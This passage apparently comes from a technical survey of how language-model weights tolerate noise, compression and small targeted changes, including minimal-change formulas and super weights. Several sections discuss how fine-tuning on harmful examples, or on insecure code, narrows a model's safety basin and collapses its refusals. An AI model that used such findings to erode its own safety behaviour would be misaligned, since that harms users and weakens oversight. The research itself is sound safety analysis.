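The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The disc has λ = 1 and m = 1, and the cross has λ = ½ and m = 2. If each weight either adds a squared term to the loss or has no effect on it, λ is half the number of weights that affect the loss. Twice λ therefore serves as an effective number of weights, which is 2 for the disc and 1 for the cross.

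The exponent can depend on the tolerance, as Bushnaq and colleagues show with a loss that has a small squared term. For the loss 0.0001w² + w⁴, the two terms are equal at w = 0.01, where the loss is 2 × 10⁻⁸. At tolerances well above that loss, the fourth-power term dominates and the exponent is about ¼, so the weight counts as half a parameter. The exponent rises to about ½, or one full parameter, at tolerances well below it.

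### Does the coefficient predict compressibility?

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested whether models with a lower coefficient are easier to compress. Their argument is that rounding d weights to a grid moves the model within a small cell, and the loss stays within ε if the cell fits inside the low-loss region. Setting the two volumes equal gives a requirement of about

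(λ / d) × log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight. With ε = 0.0001, this is 6.6 bits for the disc and 3.3 for the cross.

A cell can have the same volume as the low-loss region without fitting inside it. A square with the same area as the cross has sides of 0.47. The loss averages 3.5 times the tolerance over this square and reaches 31 times the tolerance at its corners. Volume is therefore closer to a measure of typical damage than of worst-case damage.

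The experiments used Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, which have public checkpoints from throughout training. To estimate λ, Urdshals and colleagues moved the weights randomly near their trained values, with a bias towards low loss and towards those values, and multiplied the average rise in loss by 30. They then compressed each checkpoint until its loss had risen by 0.5, which multiplies perplexity by 1.65.

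The main compression method was quantization, with evenly spaced levels over a range chosen to keep the loss low. As training continued, λ rose and the models needed more levels. Within each model, a straight line fitted the relation between λ and the precision needed with an R² of at least 0.98, though the fit excluded some checkpoints. Setting the range by the largest weight gave worse fits. The theory predicts that the relation is linear in bits, the logarithm of the number of levels. The paper describes the fit as linear in bits in one place and in levels in another, and the two are hard to tell apart over a narrow range.

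The other methods gave weaker results:

- **Factorisation** replaces matrices with products of smaller ones. Models with a higher λ could mostly bear less of it, but for the largest model the relation levelled off late in training.
- **Pruning** removed random attention heads, followed by 1,000 steps of retraining. The loss curves were too uneven for a comparison with λ.
- **Relative noise** had a critical level that mostly fell as λ rose, as the theory predicts.
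- **Absolute noise** has the same standard deviation for every weight, and its critical level had no simple relation to λ.

Urdshals and colleagues suspect that absolute noise behaves differently because weight sizes change during training. If all the weights in a layer double and a later normalisation cancels the effect, the function stays the same, but noise of 0.01 per weight is half as large relative to the weights. The critical absolute level therefore doubles, while the critical relative level does not change. A rise in λ can lower the critical absolute level while growing weights raise it.

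λ and the number of quantization levels both rise with training, so the strong fit between them is less informative than it looks. Plotting the levels against the training step gives similar curves, so λ may predict little that the step does not. The estimate also can't count effective weights at this scale. The models have up to 6.9 billion weights, but the estimate stays below about 325 unless the average loss during the random walk exceeds 10.8, which is the loss from guessing uniformly over Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens. Because the estimate changes with the settings of the random walk, as the researchers acknowledge, it works better for comparing checkpoints of one model under fixed settings.

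The trend supports the idea that longer training uses up spare capacity, as do noise experiments on other models. A weight change that barely affects behaviour at one checkpoint may have a larger effect at a later one.

### Unused or rarely used

A direction that matters for only a few inputs looks almost flat on average. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 on every input, and another has a curvature of 1,000 on one input in 100,000 and zero on the rest. The second has an average curvature of 0.01, so it looks a hundred times flatter than the first, but removing it could ruin the answers that depend on it.

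Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed low-curvature weight directions from the language model OLMo-2 7B. They estimated each direction's curvature from how strongly the layer's inputs vary along it and how strongly the loss responds to its outputs. In three feedforward layers, they kept only the highest-curvature directions, which together accounted for 60% of the total curvature. Perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8, but the effect on individual abilities varied widely.

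| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It recalled common facts, such as a country's largest city, almost as well as the original, but its accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. The flat directions served narrow purposes that a test of logical reasoning would miss. *COMPACT* (2025) relies on the same effect when it deletes the embeddings of rare tokens. Benchmark scores hardly change because common tokens dominate the benchmarks.

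Other weights are active but don't improve the model's predictions. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights and calculated the 331 million direct connections that those weights create between tokens, learned features and outputs. Because so many connections share a few hundred dimensions, some arise as side effects. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the probability of "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection affects the output about a thousand times less than the most influential connections from "IN", because other paths outweigh it, and the small effect it does have raises the loss.

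Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights. For each connection, they measured how much it changes the output and whether removing it raises or lowers the loss. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But in a random sample, only 12.7% had no effect at all, and 47.6% lowered the loss on average. A connection can also help on some texts and hurt on others, so an average near zero does not show that it has no effect. These figures also don't show how many of the original weights could be removed, because each connection is a product of several matrices and can't be deleted on its own.

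Comparing outputs input by input helps to separate unused directions from rarely used ones better than comparing average loss, since two different functions can have the same average loss. Bushnaq and colleagues define "behavioral loss" as the mean squared difference between the outputs of the changed and original models, which is zero only if every output on the data stays the same. For detecting rare uses, the largest difference on any input is more informative than the mean. The comparison has to come before any retraining, which can hide the damage. It also has to include changes in several directions at once, because two weights may have no effect when changed separately but have one when changed together, as in w₁²w₂² when both weights start at zero.

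The sample has to be large enough to include rare cases. If a direction matters for one input in a million, 200 independent prompts have a 99.98% chance of including no such input, while 10 million have about a 0.005% chance. Targeted tests, such as questions about obscure facts, can find some of these rare cases with far fewer inputs.

Weight decay, a common training rule, steadily shrinks all weights. If a direction never affects the loss, nothing counteracts the decay, so its weights should end up near zero. A large weight along a seemingly unused direction may therefore serve some rare input. It could also be a by-product of other connections, like the one from "IN" to "utions". Only a test on inputs that activate the direction can distinguish these explanations.

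## Experiments that add random noise to the weights

Researchers can test how well a model tolerates weight changes without knowing which directions the model uses. They add random noise to the weights, run the model on a benchmark, and increase the noise until the score falls. This test measures the effect of typical perturbations and can miss the worst ones.

### How a noise test works

The noise can be absolute, with the same standard deviation σ for every weight, or relative, with a standard deviation proportional to each weight's magnitude. Suppose the weights in a matrix have a root mean square of 0.02. Absolute noise with σ = 0.001 then changes the matrix by about 0.001 / 0.02, or 5%, in the Frobenius norm. Relative noise with a standard deviation of 5% of each weight's magnitude makes a change of about the same size.

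The next step is to run the model at several values of σ, with several random seeds for each, since a single draw may be unusually harmful or harmless. In their work on analog chips, Feng and colleagues tested language models on all 1,319 GSM8K questions at seven noise levels with three seeds. Each seed fixed one set of weight errors for the whole run, simulating a model programmed into one chip. They added no noise to the embedding and unembedding matrices, which stay digital in their hardware. Adding noise to those matrices as well could change the result at the same σ.

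The *critical noise level* is the σ at which the score falls by a set amount, so it depends on the amount chosen. In one test by Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B's score on programming problems was 0.88 without noise, 0.80 at σ = 0.003, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. The critical level is 0.003 for a drop of 0.08, but about 0.005 for a drop of half the original score.

The spacing between the tested noise levels also limits how precisely the threshold can be measured. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, tested five image classifiers at eight levels of absolute noise, with one seed, and reported the lowest level that reduced accuracy by at least 10 points. For ResNet-50 this level was 0.001, which reduced accuracy by 49.5 points, from 81.2% to 31.7%. The next level down was 0.0005, so the 10-point drop happens somewhere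 between the two.

### Why random noise looks mild

A small random perturbation of d weights typically has only 1/√d of its length along the gradient of a given output, so the worst perturbation of the same length changes that output about √d times as much as the random one does. For 7 billion weights, √d is about 84,000.

Running more random trials hardly helps to find the worst case. The component of a random perturbation along the gradient is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1/√d times the perturbation's length, where d is the number of weights. With about 7 billion weights, reaching even 1% of the worst case would take a draw about 840 standard deviations from the mean, which no feasible number of seeds will produce.

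Part of this factor arises at the layer's input and part at its output. For a given input, random noise in a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix changes the layer's output about 1/64 as much as a perturbation of the same Frobenius norm that acts only along that input's direction. This change also points in a random direction, so only about 1/64 of it lies along the direction that matters to the final output. Together these give a factor of 64 × 64 = 4,096, the square root of the number of weights in the matrix.

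The gap is smaller for a group of outputs, because noise that barely changes one output may still change another. For 100 outputs with perpendicular gradients of equal length, the ratio falls from 84,000 to 8,400 when we measure the length of their combined change.

Curvature also matters for larger noise. The linear effect of noise on the loss averages to zero, but upward curvature raises the average loss. Suppose the gradient is zero and the loss curves upwards equally along 1 million of 7 billion perpendicular directions and is flat along the rest. A perturbation confined to the curved directions then raises the loss 7,000 times as much as a random one of the same length.

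### Basins along random directions

Chen and colleagues tested chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, mathematics with GSM8K, programming with HumanEval, and safety with AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. For each plot, they picked one random direction, moved the weights along it in steps, and measured the scores. Other random directions gave nearly identical curves.

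Qwen2.5-7B's scores stayed at 0.76 for general knowledge and 0.84 for mathematics up to σ = 0.0015. Its programming score on HumanEval varied between 0.86 and 0.89 over the same range, a difference of about five of the 164 problems. Its safety score stayed at a perfect 1 up to σ = 0.001. Beyond this flat region, or basin, the scores collapsed.

The width of the basin depended on the model and the ability. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was as wide as the general-knowledge basin, while the programming basin was narrower. In Mistral, the safety basin was much narrower than the general-knowledge basin. Among Qwen2.5 models, the performance of the model with 0.5 billion weights declined gradually, with no clear basin, and the 32-billion model's basin was almost twice as wide as the 7-billion model's. Three models that process both images and text also had basins, which were widest for reading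 text in images and narrower for safety and for questions about charts.

To estimate how common flat directions are, the researchers applied a binomial test with 100,000 samples to Qwen2.5-7B's safety score. They concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the score exactly unchanged at σ = 0.01, and more than 65% do at σ = 0.02. The 90% claim can be supported with far fewer samples. If 44 random directions in a row leave the score unchanged, we can already be 99% confident in it, because 0.9^44 is just under 0.01. Almost a tenth of random directions could still change the score, and the directions found by search are far too rare to affect the percentage.

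The noise levels in the paper are hard to reconcile. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B solved no programming problems at σ = 0.006, and its safety score was constant only up to 0.001. In another, nine copies of the same model with noise of 0.01 were asked for help with hacking, and all refused in fluent English. The experiments may have scaled the noise differently, so the 0.01 in the binomial test cannot safely be compared with the levels in the other experiments.

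The nine copies worded their refusals differently, even though each always chose its most likely next token. Chen and colleagues see this as evidence that a basin is more than a threshold effect, in which the noise is too weak to change any token.

Basins appear mainly on benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong rather than scoring its probability. If an answer has a margin of 1, noise that reduces the margin to 0.1 leaves a right-or-wrong score unchanged, but slightly more noise changes the answer. A model can therefore be close to failing even when its score has stayed flat.

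### Searched directions and fine-tuning

The researchers searched for the most harmful directions by taking gradient steps that increased the damage and rescaling the direction after each step to the length of random noise. Every score had already collapsed at the smallest perturbation in their plots. This shows that the worst case is much worse than the typical one, but not by how much, because the collapse could begin at a tenth or a thousandth of that size.

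Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. The table gives the distances that several kinds of fine-tuning moved Qwen2.5-7B, with random noise for comparison.

| Change to the weights | Distance |
|---|---|
| Random noise, σ = 0.003 | 251 |
| Official fine-tuning for long texts | 152 |
| General instructions (Alpaca), learning rate 10^-5 | 3.14 |
| General instructions (Alpaca), learning rate 3 × 10^-6 | 0.25 |
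| Harmful examples (AdvBench), learning rate 10^-6 | 0.071 |

Chen and colleagues took three fine-tuning directions, rescaled them to the length of random noise, and moved the weights along each. The basin along the direction towards the long-text version was much like that of random noise. The basin along the direction from one pass through Alpaca was narrower and steeper. Along the direction from 10 steps on harmful examples, safety collapsed quickly, while general knowledge, mathematics and programming held up. Most of these curves extend much farther than the real fine-tuning moved the weights. The longer of the two Alpaca runs moved them by only about 1% of the distance of random noise at σ = 0.003.

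A similar split appeared with data from an earlier study, in which training a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The safety basin was much narrower along the gradient from insecure code than along the gradient from secure code, while the basins for general knowledge were about equally wide in both directions.

The paper takes 251 as the size of the basin and places all common fine-tuning inside it. However, its measurements include a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that was trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek model and ended up at a distance of 359 from its starting point. Staying within 251 would not guarantee safety either, because that distance applies to random directions.

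Chen and colleagues also argue that random noise should do at least as much damage as benign fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is meant to improve the model. Their results on a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights contradict this when noise and fine-tuning move the weights the same distance. Noise with σ = 0.005 raised the model's loss on the kind of text it was originally trained on from 3.05 to 3.07. Fine-tuning on C4, another collection of web text, raised that loss to 3.51, although it moved the weights only a hundredth as far.

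Training with noise on the weights can widen a basin. A second copy of the GPT-2 model was trained with fresh noise of σ = 0.01 on its weights at every step. At a test noise of σ = 0.035, its loss was 3.52, compared with 7.41 for the ordinary copy. It also forgot less during fine-tuning. At the largest distance tested on C4, its loss was 6.69, compared with 8.53 for the ordinary copy. But models that tolerated weight noise better did not always forget less. A copy trained with mild noise on its activations had a lower loss than the ordinary copy under weight noise (4.97) but a higher one after fine-tuning (10.42).

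### What noise can guarantee about the worst case

A model that tolerates random noise also comes with a guarantee against worst-case changes, but only over a very short distance. The method is *randomized smoothing*, which replaces the model's score with its average score under random noise. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance D that is small compared with σ, the noisy copies around the old weights and those around the new weights are mostly the same. A score between 0 and 1 can then change on average by at most

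D / (σ√(2π)).

With σ = 0.003, this is about 133 × D. A sharper version takes account of the starting score. If the average score under noise is p before fine-tuning, then afterwards it is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score is 0.83 at a distance of 0.001, 0.61 at 0.003 and 0.02 at 0.01.

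The guarantee has almost vanished for a weight change of length 0.01, although the noise has a length of 251. This is because the guarantee must cover every direction, and a step of length σ in the worst direction can matter as much as random noise of length σ√d. Even the shortest fine-tuning run in the table moves the weights by 0.071, about seven times as far. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region. One passage in the paper gives σ as 0.03 instead of 0.003, but even with that value the guaranteed score at 0.071 would be only 0.14. The guarantee also applies to the noisy copies of the model, not to the original.

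### Longer pretraining and sensitivity to noise

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested whether models become more sensitive as they train on more text. They trained language models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens of C4. The learning rate fell to zero by the end of every run, so all the models finished at the same stage of the schedule. For a model with 30 million weights, 128 billion tokens is about 4,300 tokens per weight, while a well-known recommendation for compute-efficient training is about 20.

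The researchers scaled the noise in each matrix to the standard deviation of its weights before training. With a noise setting of γ = 0.1, a matrix that starts with a standard deviation of 0.02 gets noise of 0.002, and one that starts with 0.002 gets noise of 0.0002. The noise level does not change as the weights grow during training.

At a fixed γ, the rise in perplexity caused by noise grew steadily with the number of training tokens. Perplexity without noise kept falling, and at first this outweighed the effect of the noise, so perplexity with noise fell before it rose. With more noise, the turning point came earlier. Springer and colleagues call this eventual rise in perplexity after a change to the weights *catastrophic overtraining*.

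Fine-tuning the small models on tasks such as mathematics, code and question answering gave a similar result. At a fixed learning rate, models with longer pretraining lost more of their performance on C4. This comparison is less controlled than the one with noise, because a fixed learning rate does not guarantee that every model's weights move the same distance. When the researchers instead chose the best learning rate for each task, C4 performance still eventually declined with longer pretraining for four of the six tasks, and performance on the new task declined for two.

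They also found the effect in a larger public model. After instruction training, OLMo-1B scored about 3% worse on a test of following instructions and about 2% worse on a set of science questions if it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. Models with 7 billion weights showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, and the researchers leave open whether it would appear with more pretraining.

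A simple theory shows how more training can increase sensitivity. Suppose a network multiplies two d × d matrices together to imitate a target matrix, and learns the target's singular values one at a time, from largest to smallest. Learning a value s reduces the error without noise by s². It also enlarges both matrices, and each matrix amplifies the noise in the other. With noise of standard deviation γ on every weight, the expected error changes by about

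(2dγ² − s) × s.

If d = 100 and γ = 0.05, then 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a singular value of 2 lowers the expected error by 3, but learning one of 0.1 raises it by 0.04. Late in training, only small singular values remain to be learned, so learning each one adds more error through noise than it removes. The theory leaves out normalisation, which can instead make noise less harmful in a transformer by cancelling the growth of the weights.

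Later work suggests that the learning rate is part of the cause. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, find that lowering the learning rate during pretraining increases the curvature of the loss around the trained weights, which worsens forgetting during fine-tuning. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues for keeping the rate constant after its initial rise, and includes experiments on models with 1 billion weights pretrained on 2 trillion tokens.

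This explanation fits the OLMo results well, because the checkpoints come from a single run and the later ones have lower learning rates. It accounts less fully for the small models, whose learning rates all fell to zero, yet their sensitivity still rose with the number of tokens. However, longer runs spend more steps at low rates, which could explain part of the rise.

Chen and colleagues report the opposite trend, with a basin that widens as their GPT-2 model trains. Sensitivity may fall early in training and rise later, which could explain both results. The main GPT-2 runs used about 160 tokens per weight, while Springer and colleagues trained their 30-million-weight models on about 130 to 4,300 tokens per weight. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

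### Comparing different kinds of model

Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller = Weaker?*, tested 12 code-generation models with 350 million to 33 billion weights at five levels of absolute noise from 0.0001 to 0.01. Once the noise reached 0.003, the quantized versions mostly kept higher scores than the originals, though CodeGen-2B was an exception. The researchers suggest that quantization makes models less sensitive to small weight changes.

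The result may instead be due to how the noise was added. The experiment changed only "gradient-related parameters", and standard software stores quantized weights as integers that do not receive gradients, so the noise may have skipped most of the weights in the quantized models. A fair test would add the same perturbation to both versions, for example by first converting the quantized weights back to floating-point numbers.

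The same nominal noise level can also mean different amounts of noise, depending on the distribution. Fang and colleagues used both Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 and uniform noise between −0.003 and 0.003. The uniform noise has a standard deviation of 0.0017, which is 42% smaller.

Published critical levels differ even more in what they measure. The table combines results for the image classifiers of Alkhatib and colleagues and for three language models.

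| Model | Type of noise | Drop in score | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | absolute | 10 points | 0.0005–0.001 |
| RepVGG-A2 | absolute | 10 points | 0.001–0.002 |
| ViT-B/16 | absolute | 10 points | 0.005–0.01 |
| ConvNeXt-T | absolute | 10 points | 0.005–0.01 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | absolute | 10 points | 0.01–0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | absolute | 10 points | 0.003–0.0035 |
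| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | relative | 2% of the score | 0.03 |
| LLaDA-8B, mathematics | relative | 2% of the score | 0.09 |

EfficientNet-B0 appears to tolerate about 20 times as much noise as ResNet-50, but this could be because its weights are larger. Larger weights can raise the critical absolute noise level without changing what the network computes. Urdshals and colleagues suspect this is why only relative noise tracked the local learning coefficient in their tests. A comparison between models therefore has to divide the noise by the size of the weights.

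The size of a weight change should be divided by the norm of the layer it affects, because a ratio for the whole model can hide a large change in one layer. Alkhatib and colleagues reversed the signs of randomly chosen weights in the first layer of each classifier. The change was less than 2% of the whole model's norm, yet accuracy fell by 12 to 82 points, which they present as evidence that small weight changes can have large effects. But reversing the signs of a fraction p of a layer's weights changes that layer by about 2√p times its norm. For ConvNeXt-T, which had the largest drop, they reversed half the weights, so the first layer changed by about 141% of its norm.

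Feng and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using relative noise and training matched pairs of small models. One model in each pair was autoregressive, which means it writes one token at a time from left to right. The other was a diffusion model, which starts with masked text and fills in the tokens over many rounds. At 45 million weights, the noise level that raised the loss by 2% was 0.19 for the autoregressive model and 0.27 for the diffusion model. At 125 million weights, it was 0.28 for the autoregressive model and 0.58 for the diffusion model.

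The larger models in the table differ in the same way. The critical level of LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, is three times that of Llama-3-8B. This comparison is less certain because the models had different training data and prompts. The criterion is also strict, since 2% of Llama's score is about 20 of the 1,319 questions.

An autoregressive model cannot revise a wrong token, and every later token depends on it. A diffusion model can leave uncertain tokens until it has filled in more of the text. To test this explanation, the researchers forced diffusion models to finalize a token either at the start or eight rounds later. With the delay, the mismatch in the rest of the text fell from 0.835 to 0.265 in the smaller model. They also drew new noise in every round to see whether errors averaged out, but this gave no consistent advantage over keeping the same noise.

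Delayed choices probably do not explain the whole difference, because the small models also differed in validation loss. This loss is normally measured on existing text, where a model's own mistakes cannot spread. The way a model generates its answers still matters a great deal. At a noise level of 0.15, LLaDA-8B lost 40.4% of its mathematics score when it wrote answers in 64 rounds, but only 3.9% with 512 rounds.

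## Searches for the smallest change that alters an output

Researchers can choose a type of damage, such as one wrong answer, and look for the smallest weight change that causes it. A noise test instead fixes the size of the change and measures the damage. Chen and colleagues found directions along which every score had collapsed by the smallest step they plotted, but they didn't show how small a harmful change can be. Evans and Tanner derived a formula for the size of the smallest change to a single layer that produces a chosen output.

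### The smallest change to one layer

Suppose a layer receives the input z, and we want the network to give a different output. We first trace the desired output back through the later layers to find how far this layer's result has to move. Call that movement m. We then need the smallest matrix ΔW that turns z into m, which is

ΔW = m zᵀ / ‖z‖².

The smallest weight change that moves a linear layer's output by m on input z has Frobenius norm ‖m‖ / ‖z‖. The four-weight layer from the beginning has input (1, 1) and logits 3 and 4. To make both logits 3.5, the output must change by (0.5, −0.5), which has length 0.71. The input has length 1.41, so the smallest weight change has norm 0.5. This change adds 0.25 to both weights in the first row and subtracts 0.25 from both in the second.

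No smaller matrix can work, because any other solution equals this one plus a matrix that maps z to zero. The added matrix is perpendicular to the original solution, so it makes the change larger without affecting the output.

The smallest change that alters the output for a single input has rank one, so its spectral norm equals its Frobenius norm. Random noise spreads over thousands of directions, so in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix its spectral norm is only about 1/32 of its Frobenius norm.

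With several inputs, we have to specify what happens to each of them. If the columns of Z are the layer's inputs and the columns of M are the required movements, the formula becomes

ΔW = M Z†,

where Z† is the pseudoinverse of Z, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. Suppose the four-weight layer has a second input, (1, 0.9), whose output must stay the same. The smallest change now has a norm of 9.5, 19 times as large as before, because the layer has to treat two almost identical inputs differently. If the second input is (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the first, the norm stays at 0.5. Breaking one answer can therefore take a much smaller change than breaking it while preserving the answers to similar questions. If there are too many inputs for one matrix to satisfy all the requirements, the formula gives the closest possible fit.

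The first step, tracing the output back, requires the later layers to have an inverse near the current point. ReLU has no inverse where a unit is inactive, but the formula still works if the relevant units are active both before and after the change. For operations that merge several numbers into one, Evans and Tanner pick one of the possible earlier values, which gives a change that works but may not be the smallest.

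There is no such formula for changing several layers at once. However, allowing more layers to change cannot increase the smallest total change needed to alter the output, because the extra layers can be left as they are.

### A limit for any architecture

Evans and Tanner's margin-Lipschitz theorem, which gave the exact threshold for the four-weight layer, covers changes to any number of layers and needs no inverse. Overturning an answer moves the output by at least margin / √2, since the shortest way is for one logit to rise and the other to fall by half the margin each. With a Lipschitz constant K for the weights, this takes a change of at least

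margin / (√2 × K).

The factor is √2 when we measure a change by its Euclidean length, 1 when we measure it by the sum of its entries' absolute values, and 2 when we measure it by the largest of those values.

The exact formula and the theorem can differ because later layers do not stretch all directions equally. Suppose the layer after the changed one multiplies by diag(10, 0.1). Moving the first logit by 1 requires the changed layer's result to move by 0.1, while moving the second logit by 1 requires it to move by 10. The theorem's limit has to be based on the smaller movement, so it is 100 times too low for an output change that lies entirely in the second logit.

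The theorem's limit is a lower bound on the size of the smallest harmful change, and the smallest harmful change found by a search gives an upper bound.

### Tests on small networks

Evans and Tanner tested the exact formula on a five-layer classifier with two input features and four classes. The classifier uses LeakyReLU, which is invertible because it shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. For one input, they calculated the smallest change to each layer that would just reverse the order of the top two logits and leave the other two unchanged. They then searched for a change by training one layer at a time towards the wrong answer, with a penalty on the size of the change. The table shows the size of each change and whether it flipped the answer.

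| Layer | Formula | Search, penalty 1 | Search, penalty 100 | Search, penalty 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566, flipped | 0.043, no | 0.022, no |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654, flipped | 0.126, no | 0.074, no |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264, flipped | 0.130, no | 0.087, no |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.195, flipped | 0.110, flipped | 0.090, no |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.406, flipped | 0.112, flipped | 0.091, no |

No successful change was smaller than the formula's value. With a penalty of 1, the search went far past the point where the answer flipped, so its changes were up to about four times as large as necessary. With a penalty of 100, the two successful changes were only 6% and 7% larger than the formula's values, and most of this excess is also overshoot. A straight line between the margins at penalties of 100 and 200 reaches zero at 0.104 for layer 4 and 0.105 for layer 5, the same values the formula gives.

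The formula gives the smallest change that produces one particular output, but a smaller change might produce a different wrong output. For the last layer, the smallest change that flips the answer moves only the top two logits. For earlier layers, a change that also moves the other logits could be smaller. The layer 2 results are weak evidence of this, since the same straight line would reach zero at 0.174, below the formula's 0.198. However, 0.174 is an extrapolation, because neither of the two searches on that line flipped the answer.

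A second experiment used a ten-layer linear network with 32 units in each hidden layer. Evans and Tanner trained it on 1,000 points, changed the label of one point, and retrained it with a penalty on the distance from the original weights. When they let layers 1 to k change together, the total change shrank as k grew. When they let only one layer change, the first layer needed the largest change. The required change was much smaller for the second layer, rose gradually with depth, and fell again at the last layer.

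The theorem's bound stayed below the observed changes and followed their trend from layer to layer. It was much closer to them than its worst-case dependence on depth would suggest. Part of the remaining gap comes from the test, because the theorem concerns one point, while the retrained network also had to keep the other 999 labels correct.

For a change to one layer of this network, K is the norm of the product of all later matrices, times the length of the layer's input. This value is exact because the output is a linear function of any one layer's weights. Evans and Tanner found similar patterns in networks with ReLU and tanh, but the same formula for K does not give a guarantee for those networks. For example, the column (1, −1) followed by the row (1, 1) gives a product of zero, but with a ReLU in between, the two matrices turn x into |x|, which has a slope of 1 or −1.

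### Pruning and low-rank compression

Evans and Tanner next applied the theorem to a ResNet18 image classifier, one of their networks that behave normally until someone compresses them. For one image with a margin of 2.55, they estimated K at about 564. The theorem then implies that only a change larger than about 0.0032, which is 2.55 / (1.41 × 564), can flip the answer. They then removed increasing shares of the weights, starting with the smallest.

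| Weights removed | Size of change | √2 × K × size | Margin after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0020 | 1.61 | 2.55 |
| 12% | 0.0135 | 10.76 | 2.55 |
| 16% | 0.0726 | 57.77 | 1.23 |
| 17% | 0.0914 | 72.87 | −2.83 |

At 10%, the value in the third column is below the margin, so the theorem rules out a flip. Evans and Tanner report that this guarantee ends at 11%. Their figures for that level are inconsistent, but both the size they list and the size their bound implies are above 0.0032. The answer flipped at 17%.

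The two percentages make the theorem look more precise than it is. Pruning removes the smallest weights first, so removing the first 10% changes the weights very little, and each further percent adds much more. The output flipped when the size of the total weight change was between 0.073 and 0.091, which is 23 to 29 times the theorem's limit. This factor reflects both any slack in the limit and the fact that pruning does not move the weights in the most harmful direction.

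When we know the change exactly, we may not need a limit at all. Low-rank compression keeps only the largest singular components of a matrix. If it affects only the last layer, each discarded component shifts the margin by

σ × (δ · u) × (v · z),

where σ is the component's singular value. The term v · z measures how much of the layer's input lies along the component, and δ · u measures how much the component favours the winner over the runner-up. If either term is zero, removing the component does not affect the margin. These are the same two kinds of unused direction that let a layer lose most of its rank without harm. For an ordinary image with a margin of 19.24, reducing ResNet18's last layer from rank 10 to rank 6 shifted the margin by 6.00, so the answer stayed the same.

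Language models do not satisfy the exact formula's conditions, so Evans and Tanner replaced the inverse of the later layers with a linear approximation based on their Jacobian. They applied it to Phi-2, a language model whose token vectors have 2,560 entries, and found that later layers, such as layer 30 of 32, were more sensitive than earlier ones. The approximation suggests that compression to about rank 1,900 would leave the outputs unchanged on the texts they examined. The margin-Lipschitz limit is stricter and allows compression only to about rank 2,100. As with pruning, similar ranks can correspond to weight changes of different sizes, because compression discards the smallest components first.

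The two figures for Phi-2 and the threshold for ResNet18 are not guarantees. The theorem requires a K that holds for every set of weights the change could reach. Evans and Tanner estimated K for ResNet18 only at the original weights, using power iteration, a method that finds the steepest direction by repeated multiplication. The network could be steeper a short distance away. Suppose a margin of 1 falls by 2 for each unit of weight change at the original weights. At that rate, the answer would hold up to a distance of 0.5. But if the rate rises to 10 after a distance of 0.1, the answer flips at 0.18.

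In Evans and Tanner's pruning test, the estimates of K range only from 562.7 to 564.1, a variation they attribute to the random starting point of the power iteration. This narrow range does not show that the slope is the same everywhere. A certificate would need an upper limit on the slope over the whole region between the original and the changed weights.

### Why local limits come closer

A norm product would have given a far smaller safe distance for these networks, because it is calculated as if every layer stretched the error as much as it can. Evans and Tanner avoid this by combining the layers before taking a norm. Their K for the linear network uses the norm of the combined matrix, and their K for ResNet18 uses the Jacobian of the whole network. Both also use the actual length of the layer's input, and the Jacobian includes the actual slope of every nonlinear function.

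Tsai and colleagues' bound multiplies the row sums of the later layers. It is looser in deep networks, but it is guaranteed to hold for changes to one layer, because the row sums limit how much the later layers can amplify an error of any size. A Jacobian at one point gives a closer estimate without this guarantee, since the network may be more sensitive nearby.

### Single weights that ruin a model

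*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting a single weight of Llama-7B to zero raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211 and lowered its average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 70.1% to 35.1%. The paper calls such a weight a *super weight*. Removing the 7,000 other weights with the largest magnitudes instead, some of them larger than the super weight, raised perplexity only to 6.08 and lowered accuracy only to 69.2%.

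A super weight matters so much partly because its input is unusually large. It sits in the second matrix of an early feedforward layer, where it multiplies this input to produce an enormous number. The residual stream then carries that number through the rest of the model, at the same position and with the same size for every prompt. Yu and colleagues could therefore find super weights by running one prompt and looking for spikes in the inputs and outputs of these matrices. They found between one and six in each model they examined.

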